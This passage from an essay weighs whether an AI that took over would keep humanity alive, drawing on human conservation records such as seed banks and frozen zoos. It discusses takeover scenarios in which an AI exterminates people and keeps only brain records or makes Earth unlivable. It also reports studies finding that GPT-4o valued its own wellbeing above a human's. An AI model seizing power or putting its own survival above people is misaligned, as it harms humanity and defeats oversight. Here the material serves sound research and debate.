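Other interests can be satisfied only by the original. Few people who love a painting would accept a photograph in its place, and an AI with similar tastes might refuse to replace people with a file. But museums protect originals by preventing change, keeping them behind glass and at a steady temperature. An AI that valued authenticity as a curator does might therefore keep the original people but prevent them from changing, which would be no better for them than being replaced by a file.

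An AI has much reason to keep people living only if it is interested in what they will do next. Musk assumes such an interest when he argues that an AI would want to see how humanity develops. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could learn about the world without anything like curiosity. They also share Patel's objection that an AI which did value interesting things could make something more interesting than people. Even if something like humans were the most fascinating thing possible, they expect the result to be horrible. Their reply is strongest against an AI that wants to make every atom as interesting as possible. It is weaker against an AI content to leave one planet alone and watch, which could keep people even if something else would be more interesting.

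### What a record does to the case for the living

Turchin's argument from option value depends on people being irreplaceable. In a forum discussion with him, a commenter replied that an AI could wipe out everyone now alive and lose very little if it kept a few yottabytes of data in cold storage, encoding people's genomes and the wiring of their brains. It could then recreate people if it ever needed them. A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes, so a few of them come to several hundred terabytes for each living person, a trivial amount for the AI the commenter had in mind, which ran on the whole output of a star. The commenter compared wiping out people to wiping out bacteria, which loses nothing as long as anything the bacteria might have provided can be rediscovered later.

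Suppose, as a made-up example, that the information in humanity is worth 100 units to an AI, that a record would capture 99 of them, and that keeping people alive uses resources worth 2. Without the record, the AI gets 100 units by using 2. With the record, it would use 2 to get the one unit the record missed, so it does better without the people.

The argument works against any motive that information can satisfy, which includes option value and most kinds of historical interest. It fails against kindness in Christiano's sense. A record gives people who want to go on living little of what they want, so a kind AI would still have nearly all of its reason to spare them after making one. The commenter's bacteria differ from people in having no wishes for the AI to consider.

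Turchin also replied that an AI would preserve people to avoid a small risk to itself. He guessed that a young AI should give at least a 10% chance to living in a simulation and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens one day. In each case he put the chance that preserving people would make some difference at 10%, so sparing them would remove a risk of about 2% to the AI's survival. Records might not be enough, because whoever ran the simulation could reward only AIs that kept people alive. Turchin wanted humanity to commit itself to simulating unfriendly AIs, and to specify that an AI which merely freezes everyone does not count as friendly. The commenter answered that the result depends on how small the risk is, and that even if the argument is sound, an AI might not know or believe it when it had to decide.

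They also disagreed about timing. Turchin thought that recording everyone's brain would take a lot of a young AI's resources, and that it might have to keep people alive in the meantime. By the time it could easily make the records, it would have far more matter available and less use for the atoms in people. As a compromise, he suggested housing everyone in a space station. The commenter thought that by the time either was possible at scale, freezing or chemically preserving brains would take very few resources compared with the station. If so, the period in which people were safe because nobody had copied them could be short.

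Even a kind AI might keep only records of people if its kindness were slight enough. Christiano accepted that the possibility of storage matters if an AI gives people only a trillionth of its resources, but he did not think people would have to die if it gave them a billionth.

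## The sceptical reading: human conduct says little about an AI

Christiano and Soares disagree about how a slightly kind AI would treat people, but both test their ideas against how people treat cows, fish and wild places. Sceptics doubt that human conduct is a guide. They argue that human evolution and culture produced the motives that lead people to save species, and that an AI with a different origin has no particular reason to share them. If they are right, neither seed banks nor the neglect of the giant earwig is evidence of how an AI would treat humanity.

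Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptics in this sense as well as pessimists. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe the human preference for preserving nature as "another weird contingent drive", meaning one that could easily have turned out otherwise. They think an AI is unlikely to share it, and their argument about what a preserver would do to people is only a fallback in case one does.

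### Where human kindness came from

*Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, suggests why people wince when a rock falls on somebody else's toe. Early hominids competed in groups and needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but hominids' brains were similar, so each could use its own as a model of the others. Evolution therefore produced a way of running one's own mind with another person's knowledge and wishes. This pretence affects one's own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and think the real history is more complicated.

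An AI cannot take the same shortcut. Developers make it by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. The model has to learn about humans from scratch because it doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that it could reuse to understand them. It also has no toes and no nervous system that signals pain.

On this account, other parts of kindness also have origins specific to human history. Friendship grew out of the need for allies in a tribe. It evolved before people were clever enough to reason explicitly about kinship and alliances, so family feeling, romantic love and friendship blurred into a general goodwill that can extend to anybody. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might instead have evolved exact instincts about relatives who share 50% or 12.5% of their genes, with no feeling for strangers.

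Accidents of culture also shaped human conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they are equal before Him, helped to end most slavery. They note that chimpanzees and many early human societies were not very universalist, and that few societies have tried to stay universalist for a century or two without a deeply held religion. This reading of history is disputable, and even if religion did help to end slavery, some other belief might have had the same effect.

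Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who expect an AI to be kind to a biologist who knows only living arms and expects a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, when it works well without either. They would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear by itself in an AI.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that a mind can get the benefits of kindness without being kind. Kind people presumably had more children because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. But a mind could win the same trust through a reputation for honesty or by being open to inspection. Even a mind that adopts some of its partners' aims could differ from people in how many it adopts, how long its patience lasts and what it counts as cheating. Soares thinks people might not recognise the result as niceness.

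All this explains sympathy for people and animals better than it explains seed banks and frozen zoos. People don't feel sympathy for seeds. Genebanks send them to Svalbard to protect future harvests, and an AI would have no harvests to protect. Turchin's argument from option value is less vulnerable to the sceptics' objection, because an agent doesn't need human feelings to see the use of something it cannot replace. But an AI with that motive could mostly satisfy it by keeping a record of humanity.

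### One kind mind as evidence

Christiano accepts that kindness has a complicated history, but replies that people are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and that they turned out to be at least slightly kind.

Critics can compare this argument to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Suppose there are a hundred civilisations, and each has one ruling passion drawn at random from a hundred possibilities, such as music or knots. Each asks whether the AI it builds will share its passion, and can point out that the only kind of mind it has studied, its own, has that passion. But each civilisation asked about that passion because it already had it. If an AI's passion is also drawn at random from the hundred, the chance of a match is one in a hundred.

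Christiano agrees that this would spoil an argument that AIs will like art because people do. He denies that it spoils the argument about kindness, because any creature about to build something more powerful than itself would ask whether the new thing will kill it. If ten of the hundred civilisations are kind, all hundred ask the question and ten find that they are kind. A civilisation is more likely to find itself kind if kindness is common, so the finding is evidence about how common kindness is.

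Soares thinks the standard for kindness is still chosen to fit humans, because the human way of being kind defines it. He accepts that many minds might want to satisfy the preferences of weak agents in some sense. He is much more sceptical that they would do so in a way the weak agents would find reasonable, since there are so many other ways to care. Christiano thinks this stricter standard is also easy to meet, because a helper could ask the creatures what they hate.

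Another selection effect could matter even if Christiano is right about the question. Creatures that never cooperate with strangers may never build a civilisation able to make AI. The members of any civilisation that asks whether its AI will be kind would then be kinder than typical minds. Their kindness would be weaker evidence about the AI, which can exist without founding a civilisation.

How far the one case should change someone's view depends on what they believed before and how firmly. Suppose kindness is either common, so that 90% of minds have at least a trace of it, or rare, so that one in a thousand does. Someone who considers these equally likely gives a new mind a 45% chance of being kind. A doubter who thinks there is only a 1% chance that kindness is common puts the figure at about 1%.

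Both then observe one kind mind. Using Bayes' rule, they multiply the probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing a kind mind if it were true, then rescale the results to add up to one. For the doubter, the products are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for "common" and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for "rare". The first is about nine times the second, so the doubter now thinks kindness is 90% likely to be common. The chance that the next mind is kind is then 0.9 × 0.9, or about 81%.

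The doubter's estimate changes so much because they were unsure how common kindness was among minds. Someone certain that exactly one mind in a hundred is kind would also start at 1%, but would stay there and attribute the observation to luck.

The calculation also assumes that the next mind comes from the same kind of process as the first. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this for AI. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the human rate of kindness applies to AI, and that otherwise the observer has only their starting view to go on. The table shows both versions.

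| Starting view | Chance that a new mind is kind | After one kind mind, same process | After one kind mind, 10% chance that the human rate applies to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds that kindness is common or rare | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% chance that it is common | 1% | 81% | 9% |
| Certain that one mind in a hundred is kind | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Soares's paraphrase of Christiano makes a similar argument. After seeing one mind that turned out kind, people might start with about a 50% chance that the next one will be kind too. The peculiarities of human history might lower this to 10%, but they should not lower it to 0.1% for such a weak preference. The invented numbers in the table give similar results for a sceptic who allows some chance that AI training resembles whatever made people kind. Someone could be nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness only if they were very sure either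 that kindness is rare or that the human case is irrelevant.

Christiano also thinks that a long list of accidents supports his view. If kindness needs ten independent accidents, each with a 50% chance of happening, only one mind in 1,024 has it. But if any one of the ten can produce a trace of kindness, only one mind in 1,024 lacks it. Christiano reads Yudkowsky's list (trading favours, empathy, nearby allies, religion and so on) as separate influences that each add something, and he expects other minds to have had influences of their own. A trace of kindness needs only one of these influences to work, so he would have a harder time showing that an AI would be generous.

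### What training might carry over

Language models have some influences of this kind. They are trained on human writing and human approval, as Christiano pointed out, and they are used in settings where everyone expects them to seem kind. He thinks all this is at least as good a reason to expect kindness as anything in human evolution, which was not a deliberate attempt to produce it.

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, makes a similar argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks that training on human data, or a partly successful effort to give an AI good values, might make it care about humanity as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took trivial resources. Nesov still expects humanity to lose almost all of the reachable universe.

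In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that picking up preferences from whatever concepts are around looks like a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. An AI that did this with everything in its training text would come to care about hell as much as heaven. They also think good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how an AI would act once it could reshape the world, because it would then have far more options.

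Soares expects any kindness that training produces to disappear when the AI reflects on its own motives. An AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and it might resolve the conflict by discarding the kindness. His other example is a person who enjoys sneering at opponents, has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops. Soares uses this example to show that the stronger motive does not always win, but by the same reasoning a trace of kindness could also grow.

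One objection did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human motives while people were still fairly dim, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept optimising them as they grew clever. Developers do keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that enough training on tasks where it was a serious liability would do so. Whether an AI stays kind therefore depends partly on what developers train it to do. Another participant suggested that a model trained on text begins with about as wide a range of kindness as people show in books and online. Training it to be helpful and harmless probably makes it kinder, while rewarding it for other goals could teach it to seek power.

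Competition between AIs might also wear away a slight preference for preserving people. If AIs build other AIs, those best at seizing resources will spread, and caring about people does not help with that. Greenblatt replied that, outside an all-out race, an AI that wants long-run power can do whatever it must to compete and act on its other preferences later.

### How language models say they value lives

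Researchers can at least ask current models how they weigh one life against another. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tests that psychologists had already used on people. In one test, two boats are sinking and the model can save the passengers of only one. One boat carries a human, and the other carries between one and a hundred dogs or pigs. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times. The models nearly always chose to save the human, even over a hundred animals. Their preference for humans was stronger than that of 224 American adults and much stronger than that of 249 children aged five to nine.

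In a second test, a human and a chimpanzee had the same fatal illness, and there was only one dose of medicine. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven models expressed no preference, whereas 296 American participants favoured the human. When the chimpanzee was more able, five models favoured it and two stayed neutral. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively conclude that the models may care about mental ability more than species. That would be a poor principle for people to rely on after a takeover, because a superintelligence would have greater mental ability than they do.

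The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused about 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. For pigs, cows and chickens, they approved or raised no objection in 59% of cases on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly objected. If models learn concern for animals from human text, they seem to learn the human habit of favouring some species as well.

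Some researchers treat such choices as signs of a settled system of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, used choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how strongly a model prefers each one, and calculated exchange rates between them. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of an average middle-class American.

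In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether values of this kind stay the same when the model's task changes. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes from a set of 50, such as averting a death in one of seven world regions, saving a hundred elephants or bees, receiving money, or stopping an AI's shutdown. The models faced each choice as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, for a total of 122,500 choices per model.

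The broad order of preferences hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical orders). Exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied almost twofold. Rankings were least stable among human lives, animals and the AI's own survival. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there in the school-essay setting. It did so for two regions in the video-script setting and for none in the other three settings.

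The value a model appears to place on a human life depends partly on how the question is asked. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether a new setting changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that models may recognise a test, that the tests were probably in their training data, and that describing mental abilities may have led the models to give those abilities weight.

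Using answers to predict what an AI would do with power has a more basic problem. A model gives up nothing by answering that it would save the human, while the takeover argument is about whether an AI would accept even a tiny loss to do so. An indifferent AI that understood people well could give the same answers as a kind one. Because developers reward kind answers, researchers would learn more from cruel ones.

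### Horses, cattle and wild species

Even if human conduct is some guide to how an AI would behave, we still have to decide which conduct to look at. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares chose horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and cattle, which people still keep partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful. By the same reasoning, an AI would trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment.

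The numbers of cattle and horses depend on how useful they are to people, whereas people often store samples of wild species with no immediate use in mind. Cattle are a fair comparison for humans while AIs still need people to run power stations and factories, and horses are a fair comparison for when that need ends. Wild species are a better comparison for the long period afterwards.

Horses are also a misleading precedent in that they depended on their owners for food, and owners had less reason to breed and feed them once they had cars. People feed themselves, so they could go on living without help from an AI that no longer needed them. But they would die if it took or ruined the land, air and sunlight they depend on, which is how most wild species decline. Soares and Christiano both expect an AI's industry to do this kind of damage, so wild species are the closer precedent for the danger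 they describe.

Nesov rejects factory farming as a precedent for a similar reason. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting value from them, and a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people. Horses kept for pleasure are a more hopeful case, but they are evidence that people enjoy horses, not that people are kind in Christiano's sense.

### Limits that do not depend on motive

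If the sceptics are right, the history of conservation is a very poor guide to whether an AI would have any motive to keep people alive. It can still help with Greenblatt's other question, whether a small motive would be enough. People have often failed to save species they wanted to save, and some of the causes had nothing to do with human psychology.

Nesov argues that the species now in danger are hard for people to preserve. People may not know what they are doing to a species, fail to coordinate its protection, or be unwilling to tolerate the damage it does. He thinks these problems would hardly hinder a superintelligence. A reader objected that humanity has a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species it did not care enough about, and that an agent has to want something enough to make it happen.

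Cost would matter far less to an AI, as Christiano's comparison of shares suggests, but greater wealth would help less with the other limits. Competing AIs could fail to coordinate, as governments do over fisheries, even if they were all rich. An AI would probably notice that its industry was killing people, but the neglect Greenblatt describes could still occur.

An AI might learn to revive material that present laboratories cannot, but no amount of skill can recover cells that nobody collected. Benirschke had to freeze his samples long before anyone could clone an animal from them. An AI that wanted to shelter people, or even to copy them, would likewise have to act before its industry made Earth unlivable, when it would have the fewest resources to spare.

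## What gets stored, why, and how long it lasts

Optimists and pessimists about AI both assume that people save part of what they displace, and pessimists add that people choose what is useful or charming. Both claims can be checked against recent audits that compare stored collections with lists of threatened species. Most threatened species have no samples in storage, even among plants, whose seeds are the easiest living material to keep.

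### How much is in store

Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues compared the seed collections of Kew and its partners with the list of Critically Endangered plants, those closest to disappearing from the wild. Of 6,594 such plants, the partnership held seed from 474, or 7.2%. A 2018 review had counted 156. Collectors tripled the number in about seven years, but assessors added plants to the list almost as fast, so the share rose by only about one percentage point.

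Plants close to extinction are less likely to be in storage than plants in general. Red List assessors have examined about 66,500 plants, roughly a fifth of those described, which implies a total of about 330,000. The partnership has seed from nearly 53,000, or 16%. That is more than twice the share for Critically Endangered plants, although threatened plants are one of the partnership's priorities. Rarity probably explains much of the difference, because collectors have to find the last plants when their seeds are ripe and leave at least 80% of the seeds behind so that the wild population can recover.

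Richer regions do better at storing seed from threatened plants. *Status and future of seed conservation of threatened plants* (Ensslin, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) surveyed seed banks in Europe and western Asia and found that, on average, countries had stored seed from 21% of the plants on their own threatened lists. None of the countries reached the 75% target that governments had set for 2020, though a few came close. The true share is probably higher, because about half of the institutions contacted did not reply. In Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, a network of volunteer collectors raised the share from below 50% to over 75% within four years, which suggests that other regions often lack people assigned to the job.

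Botanic gardens also hold 41% of threatened plant species, as growing specimens or seed, according to *World's Botanic Gardens Contain A 1/3 Of All Known Plant Species*, a 2017 announcement by BGCI, an international network of gardens. Assessors had listed far fewer plants as threatened in 2017 than they have now, and gardens often keep only one or a few individuals of a species.

Stores of animal cells cover fewer threatened species. The Wildlife Society summarises a study that compared San Diego's Frozen Zoo with the Red List when the collection held living cells from 965 species. These included about half of the species that are Extinct in the Wild, but only 5% of threatened amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. The researchers estimated that sampling threatened animals already in zoos and aquariums would raise the 5% to about 17%. Other cell banks hold some additional species. According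 to *FOGS*, a newer German bank has frozen living cells from 91 species, of which 81 are birds or mammals and only four are Critically Endangered. There is no complete count yet, but a biobanking centre that works with the IUCN is preparing one.

Plants that are Extinct in the Wild depend entirely on human care, but Smith, Abeli and colleagues found in *Extinct in the Wild* that dedicated seed banks reported only 11 of 39 such species. Botanic gardens grow most of the others, and six of the 39 species are in a single institution.

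| Group | Share in store | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered plants, worldwide | 7.2%, as seed in Kew's partnership | Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues |
| Threatened plants, average country in Europe and western Asia | 21%, as seed | Ensslin and colleagues |
| Plants that are Extinct in the Wild | 28%, as seed | Smith and colleagues |
| Threatened amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals | 5%, as living cells in San Diego | The Wildlife Society |

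Many of the species in store have too little material to be of much use. Only 45 of the 474 Critically Endangered plants in Kew's partnership had the 1,050 seeds from 50 parents that Kew wants for restoration work. For animals, *When to cryopreserve and when to let it go* (Brereton, Spooner and colleagues, 2025) found 50 papers that recommended how many individuals of a species to bank. The recommendations averaged 81 but varied very widely. The Frozen Zoo has about nine individuals per species or subspecies.

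Some groups are almost absent from collections. Invertebrates make up at least 95.5% of animal species, but Brereton and colleagues found little work on freezing them apart from corals and some insects. Botanic gardens hold barely 5% of the genera of mosses and other non-vascular plants, against more than half of vascular genera, according to *Ex situ conservation of plant diversity in the world's botanic gardens*. Audits also miss undescribed species. Botanists expect about three in four undescribed plants to be threatened, so the share of threatened plants in store must be lower than the audits show. Not knowing that a species exists matters less to the comparison, because an AI would know that humanity exists, but an AI that learned mostly from text might know little about peoples who left few written records.

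### Seeds that cannot be dried

Many seeds are missing from the banks because the usual method, drying and freezing, would kill them. An orthodox seed dries out on the parent plant and becomes dormant before it falls. A recalcitrant seed falls wet, often with about as much water as dry matter, and its cells are still active. *Exceptional desiccation resistance in recalcitrant seeds of Brosimum alicastrum* gives an average safe drying limit of 0.71 grams of water per gram of dry matter for 98 species with such seeds. Orthodox seeds survive at 0.1 grams or less. A bank can't simply freeze the wet seed either, because ice crystals would damage its cells.

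Most plants with these seeds are tall trees of moist tropical forests. Sarah Wyse, a plant scientist who worked at Kew, explained the likely advantage in Mongabay's *More than one third of critically endangered plants* (2018). When a tree falls and light reaches the forest floor, a seed that is already active can sprout before its competitors. It has little need for dormancy because it has no winter to survive. Oaks grow in colder places but do something similar, putting down a root in autumn so they can grow leaves quickly in spring.

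In 2018, Wyse, John Dickie and Kathy Willis estimated how many plants have recalcitrant seeds. They combined Kew's records on nearly 20,000 species with a model that uses a plant's relatives, habitat and other traits to predict how its untested seeds will behave. They estimated that 36% of Critically Endangered plants have recalcitrant seeds. The figure was 27% for the next category, Endangered, 35% for Vulnerable and 33% for all trees, according to Kew's *New techniques needed to conserve seeds of many threatened species*. The share among all plants is only about 8%. It is higher among threatened plants because many of them are trees from moist tropical forests.

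Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues studied 6,120 Critically Endangered plants missing from Kew's partnership. They estimate that 11.6% need a method other than ordinary seed banking, or 17.2% on a less cautious estimate. The cautious estimate leaves 64% of the plants unclassified, and the looser one leaves 13%. Among classified plants only, the shares are 32% and 20%. The cautious estimate is then close to Wyse's, while the looser one depends partly on guesses from a plant's family or order. *Conservation Challenges for Endemic Vascular Plants* gives 18% for a set of plants that each grow in only one region. All of these estimates are uncertain for tropical plants, because researchers have tested few of their seeds. Together they suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of the most threatened plants can't go into an ordinary seed bank.

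The main alternative is to cut the embryo out of the seed and freeze it in liquid nitrogen. Wyse said this takes up little space, as seed banking does, but needs far more research and labour. For moist tropical forests, she and her colleagues thought it might be "naïve and dangerous" to rely on storage at all.

Animals raise similar difficulties. Attempts to freeze the large, fatty eggs of fish and amphibians have so far failed, and Brereton and colleagues note that biologists understand reproduction well in only about 100 of some 40,000 vertebrate species (0.25%). Without that knowledge, a laboratory may have an animal's cells but no tested way to breed from them.

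Biology cannot explain all the gaps. Smith and colleagues used the same kind of model on 35 plants that are Extinct in the Wild and predicted that the seeds of 31 would survive drying. Yet seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39 species.

### Usefulness, charm and convenience

People store crops much more thoroughly than wild plants. The crop vault at Svalbard holds roughly 210 samples per species on average, while Kew's partnership holds about four collections per wild species. Breeders want many samples of wheat because a gene that resists a new disease may be present in only a few old varieties, and governments have an interest in future harvests. Worldwide networks of crop genebanks also existed before the large stores of wild seed began.

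Wild plants needed different sponsors from crops. Kew planned to focus its Millennium Seed Bank on wild species because many crops already had seed stores. In a contribution to the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997), Kew reported raising over £16 million for the bank, including £9.2 million from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and £2.5 million from the phone company Orange. These sponsors had much less to gain from the seeds than a government has from its wheat. This supports the optimists' claim that people pay to preserve things they do not need.

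Seed banks do not store every useful plant. *Gap Analysis of Priority Medicinal Plant Species* examined 73 medicinal plants that researchers considered a priority in Saudi Arabia. Genebanks held seed from only ten of them, in 15 samples, all at the Millennium Seed Bank in England. Difficulty in storing the seeds was not the main reason, since Wyse's team found that very few medicinal plants or wild relatives of crops have seeds that cannot be dried. A useful plant may need an organised group of users, as wheat has, before anyone pays to store it.

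The influence of a species' charm on what gets stored is harder to measure. Brereton and colleagues reviewed 525 studies on freezing cells from wild animals and recorded how researchers chose what to sample. The most common criterion was the threat to the species (135 studies), followed by convenience (121) and genetic variety (92). Mammals were the subject of 213 studies. The most frequent genus was *Panthera*, which includes lions and tigers, with only 12 studies, followed by weasels and ferrets with eight and a genus of frogs with seven.

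These counts show some favouritism towards mammals, but less than the campaigns for pandas might suggest. Part of the reason is practical, since laboratories can adapt methods they developed for cattle and mice. The review also counts only published studies, so it misses samples that many cell banks freeze routinely without publishing anything. An animal's popularity may still indirectly affect whether its cells are stored, because keepers often take a sample when a zoo animal dies or has veterinary treatment, and zoos presumably choose many of their animals because visitors like them.

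Smith and colleagues describe several ways a species can come to survive only in human care. Conservationists deliberately rescued two lizard species from Christmas Island in 2009, three years before the last wild ones disappeared. The Socorro dove survives because somebody shipped 17 birds from their Pacific island to a bird-keeper in California in 1925, long before the species was in trouble. The last record of a wild one is from 1972.

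Collectors supplying the ornamental plant trade took some species of South African cycad, a slow-growing, palm-like plant, until none remained in the wild. The same demand produced the collections that could restore them. The cycads are the closest match to the pessimists' fear, because the collectors valued the plants but had no interest in leaving them where they grew. An AI that valued people as specimens might be more dangerous than one that merely neglected them.

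### What storage costs

Seed banking is cheap because thousands of seeds fit in a jar and a freezer uses little power. *Building capacity in the conservation of exceptional plant species* (Philpott, Pence and Coffey, 2022) describes it as an efficient way to keep a lot of genetic material in a small space. In 2009, botanists De-Zhu Li and Hugh Pritchard estimated that storing plants outside their habitat can cost as little as 1% of what it costs to conserve them within it. Norway built the Svalbard vault for about 45 million kroner, less than $10 million at the time.

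If collecting and storing one Critically Endangered plant cost $10,000, a made-up figure meant to allow for an expedition, seed from all 6,120 missing plants would cost about $61 million. That is less than a thousandth of the $82.2 billion governments spend on biodiversity and landscapes each year. Some of these plants need liquid nitrogen, which would cost more, but even ten times the sum would be under 1% of that spending.

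This fits poorly with Christiano's argument that people fail to save species mainly because it requires large sacrifices. Here the sacrifice would be tiny and governments had set a target, yet most of the work remains undone. Greenblatt's remark about neglect fits better. Small tasks get done when it is somebody's job to do them, as in Flanders. Besides money, collectors need permits, trained botanists and plants that are producing seed.

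A cheap store also protects much less than a reserve. A protected forest keeps alive its insects, fungi and undescribed plants as well as the species people have listed, while a seed bank keeps only what people have collected. The 1% estimate therefore compares prices for different amounts of protection.

Frozen sperm can also cut the cost of keeping animals. Brereton and colleagues cite a simulation of captive koalas in which keepers aimed to retain 90% of genetic variety for 100 years. They would need 223 living koalas without frozen sperm, but only 17 if they regularly bred with it, which would leave zoos more money and space for other species.

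### How long seeds stay alive

Harrington's rule, which the American seed scientist J. F. Harrington proposed as a rough guide, is that a seed's life can double with each percentage point of moisture removed or each 5°C drop in temperature. The two effects multiply. A seed that goes from 10% moisture at 25°C to 5% at 0°C gains five doublings from drying and five from cooling, so it should last about a thousand times longer.

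Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts, of the University of Reading, published a more exact method in 1980. It assumes that the lifespans of the seeds in a batch follow a bell curve, so that a few die early, most die near the middle and a few last much longer. The equation is:

*v* = *K* − *p*/σ

Here *p* is the time in storage, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the lifespans, a measure of how spread out the deaths are. *K* is the condition of the batch when it went into storage, and *v* is its condition now. Both are on the probit scale, where 2 means that 97.7% of the seeds are alive, 1 means 84%, 0 means 50%, and −1 means 16%.

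A batch that starts with 97.7% of its seeds alive has a *K* of 2. If σ is 50 years, then after 100 years *v* is 2 − 100/50 = 0, so half the seeds are alive. After 150 years, *v* is −1, and 16% are alive. The table adds a second batch of the same species that starts with 84% alive.

| Years in storage | Alive, if 97.7% at the start | Alive, if 84% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 50% |
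| 100 | 50% | 16% |
| 150 | 16% | 2% |

The second batch looks only a little worse at the start, but it falls to half in 50 years instead of 100. Careful handling between the field and the freezer can therefore add decades to a collection's life.

Ellis and Roberts also worked out how storage conditions affect σ:

log σ = *A* − *B* log *m* − 0.0329*t* − 0.000478*t*²

The logarithms are to base 10, σ is in days, *m* is the moisture content in per cent and *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. *A* and *B* differ between species, but the two numbers appear to be roughly the same for all of them. Because of the last term, each further degree of cooling helps less. Going from 20°C to 15°C multiplies a seed's life by about 1.8, which is close to Harrington's doubling, but going from −15°C to −20°C multiplies it by only 1.2.

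Harrington meant his rule for temperatures above freezing, so a seed bank that applies it to a freezer will greatly overestimate how long its seeds will last. For the drop from Kew's drying room at 15°C to its vault at −20°C, the rule gives seven doublings, or a life 128 times longer, while the equation gives a life about 12 times longer.

Since nobody has kept seeds at −20°C for centuries, estimates that they can survive that long come from tests that age seeds quickly. Robin Probert and colleagues at Kew kept seeds from 195 wild species in damp air at 45°C and timed how long it took for half of each species' seeds to die. The shortest-lived species took about two and a half hours, and the longest-lived took 771 days. Plants from hot, dry places generally lasted longer than those from cool, wet ones. In a 2009 article, Li and Pritchard noted fairly widespread evidence that seeds were dying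 sooner than expected at ordinary seed bank temperatures.

A few old batches of seeds have lasted surprisingly well. A Dutch merchant collected seeds of 32 species at the Cape of Good Hope in 1803, and they lay among captured ship's papers in London until staff at Kew tried to grow them some 200 years later. Three species germinated even though nobody had controlled the temperature or moisture, but the other 29 failed.

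Modern banks have little data on how many of their seeds would grow. Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues found that keepers had tested germination in only 15% of the partnership's Critically Endangered collections. In about three-quarters of the tested collections, more than 75% of the seeds sprouted in their best test. A lower result may mean that the seeds are dead, or that nobody has yet found the right conditions for them to sprout.

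Seed banks therefore have to regrow their stock. A European guideline sets the limit at 75% of a collection's original viability, which the first batch in the example reaches after about 69 years. The keepers then sow some of the seeds, keep the plants from crossing with other varieties and harvest fresh seed. If they wait too long, too few plants grow to preserve the original batch's genetic diversity. Viability tests also use up seeds, typically 50 at a time, which is a serious loss for a collection of a few hundred. The boxes at Svalbard stay useful only if depositors keep replacing the seeds in them.

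### How stores fail

Cells in liquid nitrogen hardly age, because chemical reactions almost stop at −196°C. *Advancing Wildlife Conservation Through Biobanking in South America* describes this storage as indefinite, which is true only as long as somebody maintains it. Liquid nitrogen boils away even from a well-insulated tank, so staff or an automatic system must refill it. In March 2018 a tank at a fertility clinic near Cleveland, Ohio, warmed over a weekend, destroying more than 4,000 human eggs and embryos. In New Zealand, a refrigeration fault killed hundreds of rare snails.

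Weather, fire and war have damaged seed banks. A typhoon flooded the Philippine national genebank in 2006, and a fire in 2012 destroyed more of its collection. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, captured Wad Medani in December 2023, and looters ransacked the national genebank there. Its staff had already sent duplicates of part of the collection to Svalbard, and they sent more in 2025.

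Ukraine's national seed collection in Kharkiv, one of the largest in the world, was reported destroyed by Russian shelling in May 2022. According to the Crop Trust, the attack damaged a nearby research station, but the main store survived. Only about 4% of the collection had a duplicate in Svalbard at the time, so a direct hit could have destroyed most of it for good.

In October 2016, warm weather and heavy rain sent water into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard seed vault, where it froze. None of it reached the seeds. The Norwegian government had intended the vault to run without human help in the cold ground, but afterwards it rebuilt the tunnel in waterproof concrete.

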